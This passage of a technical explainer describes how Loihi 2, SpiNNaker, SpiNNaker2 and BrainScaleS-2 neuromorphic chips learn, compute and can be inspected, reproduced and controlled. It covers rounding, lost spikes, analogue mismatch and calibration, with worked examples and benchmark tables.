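$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r\,x - |r|\,w\,y)$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $x$ is the input on that connection, $y$ is the neuron's response to the whole input, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The third factor, $r$, is +1 after a right answer, −1 after a wrong one, and 0 for neurons that did not give the answer. The first term moves the weights towards an input the neuron classified correctly and away from one it got wrong. The second term keeps the weights from growing without limit. A conventional program would instead rescale all the neuron's weights together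 after each update, but a single synapse lacks the information to do so.

A neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, inputs of 0.8 and 0.6, and a learning rate of 0.1 has a response of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. After a right answer, the first weight changes by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.96) = 0.0224 and the second by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.96) = −0.0168. The weights become 0.6224 and 0.7832, and the response to the same input rises to 0.968. After a wrong answer, the weights would instead fall to 0.4624 and 0.6632, and the response to 0.768.

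Loihi 2 stores weights in at most eight bits, which complicates such small changes. If the smallest step is 1/128, a change of 0.0224 is 2.87 steps. In a simulator that follows the chip's arithmetic, Hajizada and colleagues round at random, so 2.87 becomes 3 with 87 per cent probability and 2 otherwise. Changes smaller than one step then add up correctly on average, whereas ordinary rounding would discard many of them. Tests with 1,280 inputs still showed errors of 5 to 10 per cent. Replaying a run exactly also requires the same random numbers.

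### An object recogniser that learns on the chip

Hajizada and colleagues tested a simpler version of this system on a Loihi 2 chip, using a robotics dataset with video clips of objects in 40 categories. A conventional pre-trained network on a GPU turned each video frame into 1,280 numbers. The chip classified the frame, a host computer checked the answer, and the chip learned from the result before the next frame arrived.

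Up to 300 neurons each store one example, called a prototype, as their weights. An input raises a neuron's potential by an amount equal to its similarity to the prototype. A constant input then raises all the potentials at the same rate, so the neuron with the closest match reaches the threshold first, and its spike silences the others. In this timing code, with a threshold of 1 and a rise of 0.02 per step, a similarity of 0.9 produces a spike at step five and a similarity of 0.8 at step ten. If no neuron has fired by a set deadline, the chip treats the input as new and assigns it an unused neuron.

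The chip did not run the full learning rule because of current software limitations, according to Hajizada and colleagues. It applied the rule only once to each neuron, while the neuron's weights were still zero. With a learning rate of 1, the rule then reduces to $\Delta w = x$, so the neuron stores the input as its weights, which never change again. After a wrong answer, the chip stores the input in another free neuron. Repeated adjustment, as in the worked example, has run only in simulation.

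The table compares the chip with three methods running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. The first is the conventional version of the same prototype method, with full adjustment. The second, Replay, keeps 800 past frames and retrains on 50 of them with each new frame to keep the network from forgetting. The third, SLDA, keeps running statistics of how the 1,280 numbers vary together.

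| Method | Hardware | Accuracy, 1 clip per category (%) | Accuracy, 25 clips per category (%) | Milliseconds per frame | Millijoules per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prototypes | Loihi 2 | 55.4 | 90.0 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted prototypes | Orin CPU | 57.0 | 93.0 | 0.54 | 3.52 |
| Replay | Orin GPU | 55.1 | 90.8 | 2.41 | 17.04 |
| SLDA | Orin GPU | 54.8 | 96.2 | 2.15 | 20.17 |

The chip learned without forgetting much. In the one-clip test, its accuracy on a category fell an average of 13 percentage points from its peak, compared with 65 for a network that simply trained on each new frame. With more data, however, SLDA was clearly more accurate.

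The energy saving is large but depends on the comparison. Loihi 2 used 341 times less energy than Replay on the GPU, but that figure reflects changes in both method and hardware. Compared with the prototype method on the Orin's CPU, the chip used 70 times less energy and was only 1.6 times faster. It saved energy despite performing more than six times as many multiplications as the conventional version. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the saving to low-power circuits right beside the memory, and to avoiding the overhead of launching each small update on a conventional processor.

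These figures also exclude the network that turns frames into numbers. In its most efficient form, that network used 6.7 millijoules a frame on the Orin's GPU, not counting idle power, while the prototype method's learning step used 1.15 millijoules. Moving only the learning to Loihi 2 would therefore save at most about 15 per cent of the total energy, or 32 per cent if learning on Loihi 2 replaced Replay.

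Learning on the chip is also only partly event-driven. The learning engine reads every synapse that can learn, even when only one neuron's weights need to change, so limiting the update to the winning neuron saved no time. Running the engine once per frame, instead of at each of the frame's 20 time steps, made the chip 5.6 times faster.

### Solving physics equations without training

Sandia has used Loihi 2 for networks that need no training. In *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Theilman and Aimone (2025) applied the chip to the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how heat flows through an object. The method divides the object into a mesh of small cells and produces a large set of linear equations, $Ax = b$, in which the value at each point of the mesh depends directly only on the values at neighbouring points.

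Theilman and Aimone gave each point 8 or 16 neurons. The matrix $A$ sets the weights between neurons, and $b$ sets a constant input to each one. Half the neurons at a point raise its estimated value when they fire, and the other half lower it, so the network settles close to the solution. The original design from computational neuroscience settled slightly off the right answer, much as a heater that responds only to the present temperature can leave a room a little too cold. An extra variable in each neuron corrects this by accumulating the error over time.

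In simulation with ordinary decimal precision, the answers closely matched those of a conventional solver. On a single Loihi 2 chip, with meshes of 103 to 967 points, they deviated by about 4 per cent on average and 8 per cent at most, which is a large error for an engineering calculation. Rounding was probably the cause. Some networks with fewer than about 200 points did not settle reliably.

Loihi 2 was also 10 to 20 times slower than a conventional processor using the best method on the same system. Theilman and Aimone estimate that the chip used much less energy, but their figure of at most about 80 millijoules per solution covers only the extra energy needed to move to a new answer, not the energy the network uses once it has settled. The approach spreads well across hardware, as tests on 32 chips indicated that more than 99 per cent of the work could run in parallel.

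The physics network is easier to understand than most neural networks because each weight follows from a known equation. An inspector can check each weight against the matrix, which is impossible with trained weights.

### Programming the chip, and Intel's plans

Loihi 2 is hard to program, partly because a network has to fit into many small memories. The object recogniser has 384,000 learnable weights. At one byte each, they would fit in the synaptic memory of three cores, but the network uses 41. This is presumably because learning synapses also store other values and each core can handle a limited number of connections. Every prototype neuron also connects to every other one to silence it, which requires about 90,000 connections for 300 neurons and would require nine million for 3,000.

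The chip's low precision adds more work for programmers. Intel's software framework, Lava, includes utilities for converting ordinary decimal weights to the chip's format, according to Intel's *Lava Software Framework*. Theilman and Aimone still had to choose a scale for each kind of number and write their neurons in Intel's proprietary assembly language.

Intel's earlier kit for Loihi offered only low-level programming, so in 2021 Intel released Lava to make the chip easier to use. Most of Lava is open source, but Intel gives the part that runs networks on Loihi only to members of its research community. Intel does not sell the hardware, so members use it through the cloud or borrow it. In May 2026 Intel archived Lava and stopped supporting it. In the notice on *A Software Framework for Neuromorphic Computing*, Intel promises a new kit based on open-standard AI frameworks and a "next-generation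 Loihi", but gives no name, date or specifications for the chip.

Some articles in early 2026 described a "Loihi 3", but in July Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented Loihi 2, along with Lava. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has since told a conference in San Francisco that he wants to spend 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture modelled on the brain. The architecture might be neuromorphic, and his benchmark is the brain's power consumption of 20 watts.

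Intel's restrictions make it harder for outsiders to check results. Hajizada and colleagues published their simulators but could not publish the code that ran on the chip, because it depends on Intel's proprietary software.

### The six operations with learning off

With learning off, Loihi 2 is nearly as easy to oversee as TrueNorth. The weights stay as the engineer loaded them. The Intel Neuromorphic Research Community's *About the INRC* notes that Lava can save and reload a compiled network. Several chips can therefore run identical copies, although moving the network to a different kind of chip is harder. An engineer can edit a weight or stop the chip in the same way as on NorthPole.

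As on TrueNorth, whole-number arithmetic and fixed time steps should make a replay produce the same spikes, provided the operator restores the starting values of any random number generators. Replaying the physics network requires this step because each of its neurons receives random noise.

The barrier also makes the chip easier to inspect. Between steps, the cores have finished their work, so an inspector can record the whole chip's state at a single moment.

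Recording everything is slow, though. Hala Point has about 4 megabytes of neuron memory per chip. Sending that much out would take nearly a millisecond even if the links between chips carried nothing else, while one time step in the object recogniser takes about 17 microseconds. Counters in each core show how many operations it has performed, but not which neurons fired or their potentials. In practice, an inspector has to choose between following a few neurons at every step and recording all of them occasionally.

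### The six operations with learning on

Once a chip starts to learn, the file that engineers loaded no longer describes the network, so an inspector has to read the current weights from the chip. Reading them can disrupt the chip's work. Hajizada and colleagues avoided a learning rule that needed to read and rewrite a neuron's weights at every update, because the chip's few management processors would have had to interrupt the cores. A full copy of the network must also include the traces, learning rates and other values that affect the next update. The copy and the original diverge once they receive different inputs.

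An operator can easily freeze the weights, since they change only when the learning engine runs. But freezing keeps any changes already learned, so the network may differ from the version that engineers tested. This complicates any law under which a system is approved only once. To restore the tested version, the operator has to reload it and lose what the chip has learned.

To replay a period of learning, an engineer needs a saved starting state, every input and feedback signal since then, and the same random numbers. This is practical in a laboratory, where Hajizada and colleagues fix the random seed and report that the whole course of learning repeats bit for bit. A robot at work would have to log everything its sensors passed to the chip. A simulator might help reconstruct what happened, but Hajizada and colleagues' simulator follows a specification described as "bit-approximate", a weaker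 assurance than the one-to-one match between TrueNorth and its simulator, Compass.

Edits are less dependable too, because later learning can undo them. The cores' memory loses its contents without power, so shutting the system down erases everything the network has learned since the last save. This gives an operator a reason to hesitate before stopping it.

The object recogniser avoids many of these problems because it only stores examples. Each neuron's weights are a rounded copy of the numbers from one video frame, so the host computer could keep its own list of the weights instead of reading them from the chip. An inspector could trace a wrong answer to a stored frame and erase that frame. The full learning rule would need only about half as many neurons, but it would blend many frames into each set of weights, so the inspector could no longer trace an answer to a single frame.

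## SpiNNaker: spiking networks simulated on a million small processors

Loihi 2 keeps its cores on the same time step by making them all wait for the slowest. In SpiNNaker, a machine that the University of Manchester built to simulate brain tissue in real time, each processor instead starts a new step when its own timer ticks. A spike that arrives late can therefore count towards the wrong step, and some spikes never arrive. As a result, two runs of the same network can differ, even though the machine is fully digital.

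Steve Furber, the principal designer of the ARM processor found in most mobile phones, also designed SpiNNaker, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Brain-Inspired Computer Approaches Brain-Like Size*. The full machine has more than a million ARM cores and has run in Manchester since 2018 (heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*).

### Neurons as programs

A SpiNNaker chip has 18 cores and no neuron circuits. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues explain in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) that each core runs a C program that stores its neurons' potentials as ordinary numbers and updates them one after another at each tick. The original design ticked every millisecond. To try a different kind of neuron, an engineer writes a different program.

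The specialised part of the chip is its router. When a neuron fires, its core sends a 32-bit packet containing only the neuron's identifier. The router looks up the identifier in a table and sends copies of the packet to any combination of six neighbouring chips and the cores on its own chip. One packet can reach thousands of neurons by branching in this way.

The receiving core uses the number to find a list of the sender's connections in the chip's shared memory. For each connection, the list gives the target neuron, the weight and a delay. The core adds the weight to the target's input for the step when the delay ends.

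### Late and lost packets

When congestion keeps an outgoing link busy, the router tries again at every clock cycle up to a set limit, then tries the next link round, and finally drops the packet, according to *Breaking the millisecond barrier on SpiNNaker*. Software on the chip can catch a dropped packet and send it again later, but the hardware can hold only one. If a second packet is dropped while the first is still held, it cannot be recovered, according to *SpiNNTools*, but the software counts these losses and reports them when the run ends.

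Packets can also arrive in the wrong step. All the cores on one board share a crystal that sets their clock speed, but crystals differ slightly, so the timers on different boards drift apart. Rhodes and colleagues corrected this by sending a timing signal every two seconds, which kept the timers on 12 boards within 5 microseconds of each other. A packet that leaves near the end of a step can still arrive in the next one. TrueNorth avoids this problem because each packet carries a delay that sets the step in which its spike takes effect, but a SpiNNaker packet identifies only its sender, so the receiving core counts the delay from when the packet arrives.

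A two-neuron example shows the consequences. Each neuron keeps 90% of its potential from one step to the next, fires when its potential exceeds 1, and then resets to zero. Two packets leave for neuron A at almost the same time, one with a weight of 1.1 and the other −0.5. A also receives 0.5 at step three. Neuron B receives 0.6 at step two and another 0.5 one step after A fires. The table shows both neurons' potentials when the two packets arrive one step apart, for each order of arrival, with spikes in bold.

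| Step | A, positive packet first | B, positive packet first | A, negative packet first | B, negative packet first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.100** | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.500 | **1.100** | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0 | **1.085** | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0.986 |

A fires once in either case, but B fires only if the positive packet arrives first. If both packets arrive in the same step, their order doesn't matter because the core adds them before updating the neuron. A then reaches at most 0.986, and neither neuron fires.

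### A square millimetre of cortex

The best-known test of SpiNNaker's accuracy compares it with NEST, a program that neuroscientists use to simulate spiking networks on conventional computers. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) ran the same model on both. The model represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses.

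They simulated ten seconds of activity in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and discarded the first second. In each of the model's eight groups of neurons, they compared how often each neuron fired, how irregular the gaps between its spikes were, and how closely pairs of neurons fired together, with this last measure taken on 200 neurons per group. The reference was a more precise mode of NEST that does not round spike times to the nearest step.

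SpiNNaker's results differed from the reference about as much as two NEST runs with different random numbers differed from each other, so by these measures the choice of machine added little error.

But SpiNNaker was slow, because the model's neurons had about ten times as many connections as the designers had planned for and the simulation used time steps ten times shorter. Rhodes and colleagues later ran the same model in real time by having some cores update neurons while others processed incoming spikes. The table includes their results and the figures they cite for two Nvidia GPUs. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

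| System | Seconds needed to simulate one second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 20 | 5.9 |
| NEST on a cluster, most efficient setting | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Tesla V100 GPU | 2 | 0.47 |
| Jetson TX2 GPU | 25 | 0.3 |

SpiNNaker's advantage in 2019 was speed. It used about a ninth of the energy that NEST had needed on the cluster but somewhat more than either GPU, which is respectable for a chip made with a much older 130-nanometre process. Most of the energy went into keeping the boards switched on. Twelve idle boards used 4.93 kilowatt-hours in 12 hours, compared with 7.11 while running the model.

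### What a statistical match can miss

van Albada and colleagues write that spike times from the different simulators "can only be compared in a statistical sense". One reason is that the model specifies probabilities of connection, not a list of connections. Each simulator drew its own connections, starting potentials and random inputs, so the individual neurons did not correspond.

The arithmetic also differed, because SpiNNaker had 16 bits for each weight and had to leave room for large sums. It stored a typical weight of 0.0878 as 0.0869 or less. Even with identical wiring, such differences would shift a few spikes, and the network's many feedback loops would spread the changes. Van Albada and colleagues could compare spikes directly only for a single neuron given the same input on both systems. In that comparison, SpiNNaker's spikes came slightly early, and NEST's came slightly late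 in its ordinary mode.

A statistical standard suits neuroscience, where nobody knows exactly when a given neuron in the model should fire. It is less suitable for a network that controls something. If one neuron makes a robot brake and another makes it accelerate, an error that swaps their outputs would not change the distribution of firing rates, even though the robot would accelerate when it should brake.

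The real-time run also lost spikes, because a core stays on schedule by discarding any it has not processed by the end of a step. Rhodes and colleagues counted 0.76 per cent fewer synaptic events than in NEST when the model received random input, and 2.98 per cent fewer when it received a steady current. The second figure is hard to interpret because the NEST run it was compared with had random input. Despite the losses, the three statistics matched well in the random-input run.

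But the losses came when the network was most active, because more spikes arrived than a core could process and it discarded the excess. Statistics taken over nine seconds can hide a failure that lasts a few milliseconds, and a failure that brief may still be important in a control system.

### SpiNNaker2

The successor chip, SpiNNaker2, was developed at Dresden University of Technology as part of the European Union's Human Brain Project. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with 152 ARM cores, each with 128 kilobytes of memory. A core sleeps until an event wakes it, and the chip can adjust each core's voltage and clock speed to its workload, which should reduce the waste on the older boards.

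Each core also has circuits for operations that are slow in software. Some calculate exponentials and logarithms, which neuron models often need. Others multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit whole numbers, so the chip can run conventional neural networks as well as spiking ones.

Learning rules are also programs, so engineers can try very different ones. In one demonstration, packets carried error signals backwards through a spiking network, which let the chip run a form of backpropagation that computes exact gradients. In another, on a prototype chip, the program removed unimportant connections during training and added new ones at random. The network reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with only 1.3 per cent of the possible connections. Training took about as long as on a desktop processor and used roughly a hundredth of the energy. Anyone inspecting such a network would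 have to track which connections exist as well as their weights.

Timing can still make runs on SpiNNaker2 differ. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) explains that the cores wake together at each tick, process the spikes from the previous step and then update their neurons. An overloaded core can fall out of phase with the others, so exact reproducibility "is not guaranteed". Each core also has a true random number generator, according to *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024). This generator draws on physical noise, so it has no starting value that can be restored to repeat a sequence. A program that has to be repeatable can use the chip's ordinary digital generator instead.

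By 2026, several institutions had SpiNNaker2 machines. TU Dresden (2025) announced the launch of its own in April 2025. Gonzalez and colleagues had planned a machine with about 5 million cores, while outside users can rent up to 656,640, according to heise online. Sandia National Laboratories, which also owns Intel's Hala Point, calls its system Braunfels and will use it to study applications in nuclear deterrence, according to its *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025). A larger system is planned for THOR, a shared neuromorphic computing project in the United States, according to Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud* (2025).

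The advertised sizes of these machines may not reflect how many neurons they can simulate in practice. The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* reports that Braunfels has 24 boards of 48 chips and simulates about 175 million neurons. That is about 1,000 neurons for each of its 175,104 cores, so the figure is presumably a rated capacity. In the cortical tests, a core on the original machine handled at most 80 neurons.

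SpiNNcloud, which sells the hardware, changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026 and announced an installation at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Sparxity (2026) says the system "is designed to deliver" 18 times lower energy consumption on event-based machine learning, which is a target rather than a measurement.

### The same network on eleven platforms

Late packets are only one reason a spiking network may behave differently on another machine. In *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*, Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023) proposed a common file format for spiking networks and used it to measure such differences. The format describes each neuron by a continuous equation, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, and each platform converts that equation into time steps in its own way. Seven software simulators and four digital chips supported the format.

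The simplest test gave a single neuron the same input on every platform. Every platform that could run the test produced the same number of spikes, mostly at the same times. On Loihi 2, the spikes came one time step late because the chip checks the threshold before adding the latest input. Two simulators, Rockpool and Sinabs, tended to fire early because they check the threshold before applying the leak.

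The other tests used whole networks. One recognised handwritten digits and passed signals only forwards. The other recognised seven Braille characters from a touch sensor and had about 40 hidden neurons with feedback connections. Pedersen and colleagues used snnTorch to train two versions of the Braille network, one for each rule for resetting a neuron after a spike. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on a selection of platforms.

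| Platform | Digits | Braille, subtract threshold | Braille, reset to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| snnTorch (simulator) | 97.9 | 92.1 | 95.0 |
| Norse (simulator) | 98.1 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Nengo (simulator) | 98.1 | 78.6 | 55.7 |
| SpiNNaker2 (chip) | 98.2 | 93.6 | 85.0 |
| Loihi 2 (chip) | 98.2 | not run | 48.6 |
| Speck (chip) | 95.4 | not run | not run |
| Xylo (chip) | not run | 85.7 | not run |

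The digit network worked almost equally well on every platform. It uses a rate code, choosing the digit whose output neuron fires most, so small shifts in timing hardly affect the answer. Pedersen and colleagues also compared firing rates in its first layer using cosine similarity, which measures whether neurons fire in the same proportions and ignores the overall level of activity. If every neuron on one platform fired twice as often as on another, the score would still be 1, the maximum. By this measure, most platforms were nearly identical, but Speck, Sinabs and snnTorch deviated noticeably, although their accuracy was close to the rest.

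The Braille network was much less portable because its feedback amplified small differences between platforms. The accuracy of the version whose neurons reset to zero fell from 95 per cent in snnTorch to 48.6 per cent on Loihi 2, a drop that testing only in snnTorch would not have revealed.

Pedersen and colleagues give three causes for the loss of accuracy: differences in how platforms implement the neurons, rounding of weights and other values on the chips, and hardware, including SpiNNaker2, that does not produce exactly the same results on every run. They did not measure how much each contributed. The results for Nengo suggest that the first can cause a large loss without the other two, because accuracy fell to 55.7 per cent even though Nengo is a software simulator that does not need to round weights for a chip. Retraining a network with the target chip's rounding might recover some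 of the loss, but they did not test this.

Analogue mismatch played no part, since every platform in the experiment was digital.

### Inspecting and replaying SpiNNaker

Individual neurons on SpiNNaker are easy to inspect. Their equations are in the source code, their potentials and weights are ordinary numbers in memory, and an engineer can choose which values to record. Recording the whole network is harder. Ten seconds of every potential in the cortical model, at four bytes per value, would take about 31 gigabytes, but the 217 chips that van Albada and colleagues used have about 28 gigabytes of shared memory. For long recordings, their software pauses the simulation, copies out the data and resumes. A robot in motion can't be paused this way. Recording also adds to a core's work, which on a busy machine may change the spikes the engineer wants to observe.

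Weights change only if the program includes a learning rule, so an operator can freeze them by leaving the rule out. Copying the files to another machine preserves the weights, but the network may behave differently there. The host computer assigns neurons to cores and skips the faulty ones, of which the 12-board machine had 283. On a machine with different faults, the neurons may be on different cores and their packets may take more or less time to arrive.

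To replay a run exactly, an engineer needs the starting state, the input, and a record of which packets the machine lost and the step in which each of the others reached each core. The engineer could then rerun one core's program on a desktop computer and get the same spikes, because the program is deterministic if it uses no true random numbers. Rerunning the whole machine without that record may produce a different history.

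Running the simulation more slowly helps prevent lost spikes. Van Albada and colleagues lost none when they ran at a twentieth of real time and spread out the sending of packets within each step. But losing no spikes does not prove that two runs would match, and a system that has to react in real time cannot be slowed down. Rhodes and colleagues call their real-time system "deterministic", citing several successful 12-hour runs and a full account of the spikes that each core processed or discarded, but they do not report comparing two runs spike by spike.

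Engineers who cannot repeat a run exactly have to test the network many times. If a fault appears in one run out of a hundred, they need about 300 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and they may not be able to reproduce it when they do.

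## BrainScaleS-2: neurons made of analogue circuits

Every spiking chip described so far stores a neuron's membrane potential as a number and updates it by arithmetic. On BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, the membrane potential is a voltage on a capacitor, which changes as current flows through the circuit. These neurons are very fast, but no two behave quite alike, and each responds slightly differently every time it receives the same input.

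### How a capacitor obeys the neuron equation

Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, describe the chip's neurons by the equation

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - V_{\text{leak}}) + I$$

This is the leaky integrate-and-fire equation with a physical part for each term. $V$ is the voltage on a capacitor, which rises more slowly if the capacitance $C$ is larger. A few transistors with conductance $g$ act as the leak, which pulls $V$ towards its resting value $V_{\text{leak}}$. $I$ is the current from the synapses. When $V$ crosses the threshold, the circuit emits a digital pulse and connects the capacitor to a reset voltage.

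The speed comes from the time constant, $C/g$. For example, a capacitor of 2 picofarads with a leak of 0.2 microsiemens has a time constant of 10 microseconds, while 10 milliseconds is common in a nerve cell. To run at the brain's pace, the circuit would need a capacitor a thousand times larger or a leak a thousand times weaker. *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* says the first BrainScaleS system, built on whole silicon wafers, also ran faster than biology because of its smaller capacitors. Engineers can slow BrainScaleS-2 down only within limits.

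The speed is useful for research that needs many repetitions. In *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) tested settings for a model of how bees find their way home in about 14 minutes, instead of the 9.6 days it would have taken at biological speed. But the same speed makes it harder to control machines. Pehle and colleagues connected a prototype to a light sensor moved by actuators of the kind used in hard drives, and even these were too slow for the chip, which could control them only "in slow motion".

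### Digital spikes between analogue neurons

The chip has 512 neurons with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 in total. Only the currents and voltages inside the neurons and synapses are analogue. When a neuron fires, it produces a digital packet with an address, and a router sends the packet to rows of synapses. Each synapse compares the address with one in its own memory. If they match, the synapse sends a pulse of current to its neuron. A 6-bit weight, a whole number from 0 to 63, sets the height of the pulse. Two synapses of opposite sign can act as one connection whose weight may be positive or negative.

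Two small digital processors on the chip can read the neurons' voltages and rewrite the weights during a run. Each synapse has an analogue sensor that measures how closely in time its two neurons fire. The processors can use these measurements to apply spike-timing-dependent plasticity or other learning rules, which engineers write in C++.

### Two neurons that should be identical

Mismatch affects each neuron's threshold, leak and other properties, and even a small difference in threshold can have a large effect. If a neuron starts at zero and receives a constant input, the time it takes to fire is

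$$T = \tau \ln\frac{V_\infty}{V_\infty - \theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold and $V_\infty$ is the level at which the potential would settle if the neuron never fired. The table compares two neurons with a time constant of 10 microseconds and thresholds of 1.00 and 1.03.

| Settling level | Microseconds to fire, threshold 1.00 | Microseconds to fire, threshold 1.03 | Spikes in 200 microseconds |
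|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 18 and 17 |
| 1.10 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 8 and 7 |
| 1.02 | 39.3 | never | 5 and 0 |

With a strong input, the 3 per cent difference in threshold delays the spike by about 6 per cent. With a weaker input, the delay is 15 per cent, and with the weakest input, one neuron fires regularly while the other never fires.

### Calibration

Engineers reduce mismatch by adjusting each neuron separately. Each of the chip's 512 neurons has 24 analogue settings, for a total of 12,288, and a number from 0 to 1022 controls each setting.

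Pehle and colleagues calibrate one property at a time. To set a neuron's threshold, for example, a program runs a short experiment to measure the voltage at which the neuron fires. If the result is 1.06 and the target is 1.00, the program lowers the setting and measures again, until the result is close enough to the target. Each chip's own processors can run the calibration, so calibrating a hundred chips need not take longer than calibrating one.

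Some mismatch remains after calibration. *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times* (2019) reports a standard deviation of about 5 per cent, so the 3 per cent difference in the example is ordinary. Calibration can also go out of date, because the circuits' properties drift with temperature and age.

### Noise that changes on every run

Mismatch stays the same from one run to the next, so engineers can measure and correct for it, but calibration cannot remove noise, which varies between runs.

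In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) gave one neuron the same current five times without changing its settings. The spike times matched well across the five runs at first, but drifted apart as the runs went on. The overall shape of the voltage stayed similar.

Counting spikes can hide such errors. *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks* (Kolesnikov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which strong noise removed roughly 30 per cent of a neuron's correct spikes but added about as many false ones, so the total hardly changed.

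### Training with the chip in the loop

Backpropagation needs a mathematical model of the network, and no model matches an analogue chip exactly. Engineers therefore use hardware-in-the-loop training, in which the chip runs the network and a conventional computer calculates the corrections. In the version by Cramer and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. The chip processes a batch of inputs.
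2. The chip's converters digitise the neurons' voltages during the run, while the system records the time of every spike.
3. A computer inserts the recordings into a software model of the network and works backwards through it with surrogate gradients.
4. The computer rounds the new weights and writes them to the chip.

The software model assumes that all neurons are ideal and identical. In the model, both neurons from the earlier example fire after 11.0 microseconds. The recording shows that one of them fired after 11.6 on the chip, so the computer bases its corrections on the recording. It still uses the ideal model to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the voltages. These estimates don't have to be exact, because the next round measures the result and allows further corrections.

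*DelGrad* (Göltz, Weber and colleagues, 2024) trains the chip without recording any voltages. It uses formulas for when a neuron fires, much like the one for $T$ above. In the formula for $T$, raising the settling level from 1.50 to 1.51 makes the neuron fire 0.13 microseconds earlier. With such formulas, the computer can calculate exact derivatives from spike times, without surrogate gradients. The method also trains the delays between neurons, which improved accuracy on the chip and seemed to make the network more stable against noise. However, the derivatives are exact only for the formulas, which assume a particular ratio between two of the neuron's time constants. Calibration has to keep the real circuits close to that ratio.

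### Accuracy, speed and energy

Cramer and colleagues tested the chip on handwritten digits reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, using a network with 246 neurons between input and output. The chip classified 97.6 per cent correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for the same network in software and 98.7 per cent for a conventional network of equal size. On spoken digits in English and German, the chip reached 80.6 per cent and the software 79.9 per cent. Without extra variation in the training data, the chip reached 76.2 per cent and the software 71.2 per cent. Cramer and colleagues suspect that noise kept the chip from memorising its training examples.

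The chip needed about 8 microseconds to recognise a handwritten digit. It could process 85,000 images a second because a reset returned all the neurons to their resting state between images. It drew about 200 milliwatts, which works out to 2.4 microjoules per image. The table shows some of the digital chips in Cramer and colleagues' comparison, including MorphIC, a small spiking chip made with the same 65-nanometre process as BrainScaleS-2.

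| Chip | Process (nanometres) | Accuracy (%) | Microjoules per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | 65 | 97.6 | 2.4 | 85,000 |
| MorphIC | 65 | 97.8 | 205 | not given |
| TrueNorth, smallest network | 28 | 92.7 | 0.27 | 1,000 |
| TrueNorth, largest network | 28 | 99.4 | 108 | 1,000 |
| Experimental digital chip | 10 | 97.9 | 1.7 | not given |

BrainScaleS-2 used about 85 times less energy than MorphIC at similar accuracy, but slightly more than the 10-nanometre chip. A newer manufacturing process can therefore offset the advantage of analogue neurons, at least on this small task. The comparison is rough because the research groups measured energy in different ways.

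The figure of 2.4 microjoules also leaves out the FPGA, a reprogrammable digital chip that controls each experiment and passes data to and from BrainScaleS-2. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports that 24 FPGA boards need roughly 400 watts, or about 17 watts each. If one such board served the chip in the digit test, it would add about 200 microjoules per image, roughly 80 times what the chip itself uses. The boards date from the first BrainScaleS system, and a product could use something much more efficient, but for now the analogue circuits save energy only when the chip is counted alone.

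### Moving trained weights

Training in the loop fits the weights to one chip's mismatch. To test how much mismatch it could handle, Cramer and colleagues gave the neurons' thresholds and time constants a spread of up to 50 per cent. Training worked almost as well with a spread of up to 30 per cent, which suggests that it could replace most of the calibration.

When Cramer and colleagues loaded weights trained purely in software onto the chip without further training, the error was higher even on calibrated neurons, and the gap grew sharply as they detuned the neurons further. The loss was larger on the first BrainScaleS system. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), the accuracy of a small digit-recognition network fell from 97 per cent in software to about 72 per cent on the wafer, and training in the loop then raised it to 95 per cent.

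Direct tests of moving trained weights from one BrainScaleS-2 chip to another are hard to find. Accuracy could drop more than it does when the weights come from software, because the weights would include corrections for the first chip's mismatch, and the second chip has a different mismatch. If each chip's thresholds vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the difference between corresponding neurons has a standard deviation of about 7 per cent.

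*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) shows that a learning procedure can move between chips. Three prototype chips learned to play a simple video game, and the settings that governed how they learned were moved among them. All nine combinations of chip and settings worked. Each chip still learned its own weights from scratch, so the experiment does not show that what one chip has learned can be moved to another.

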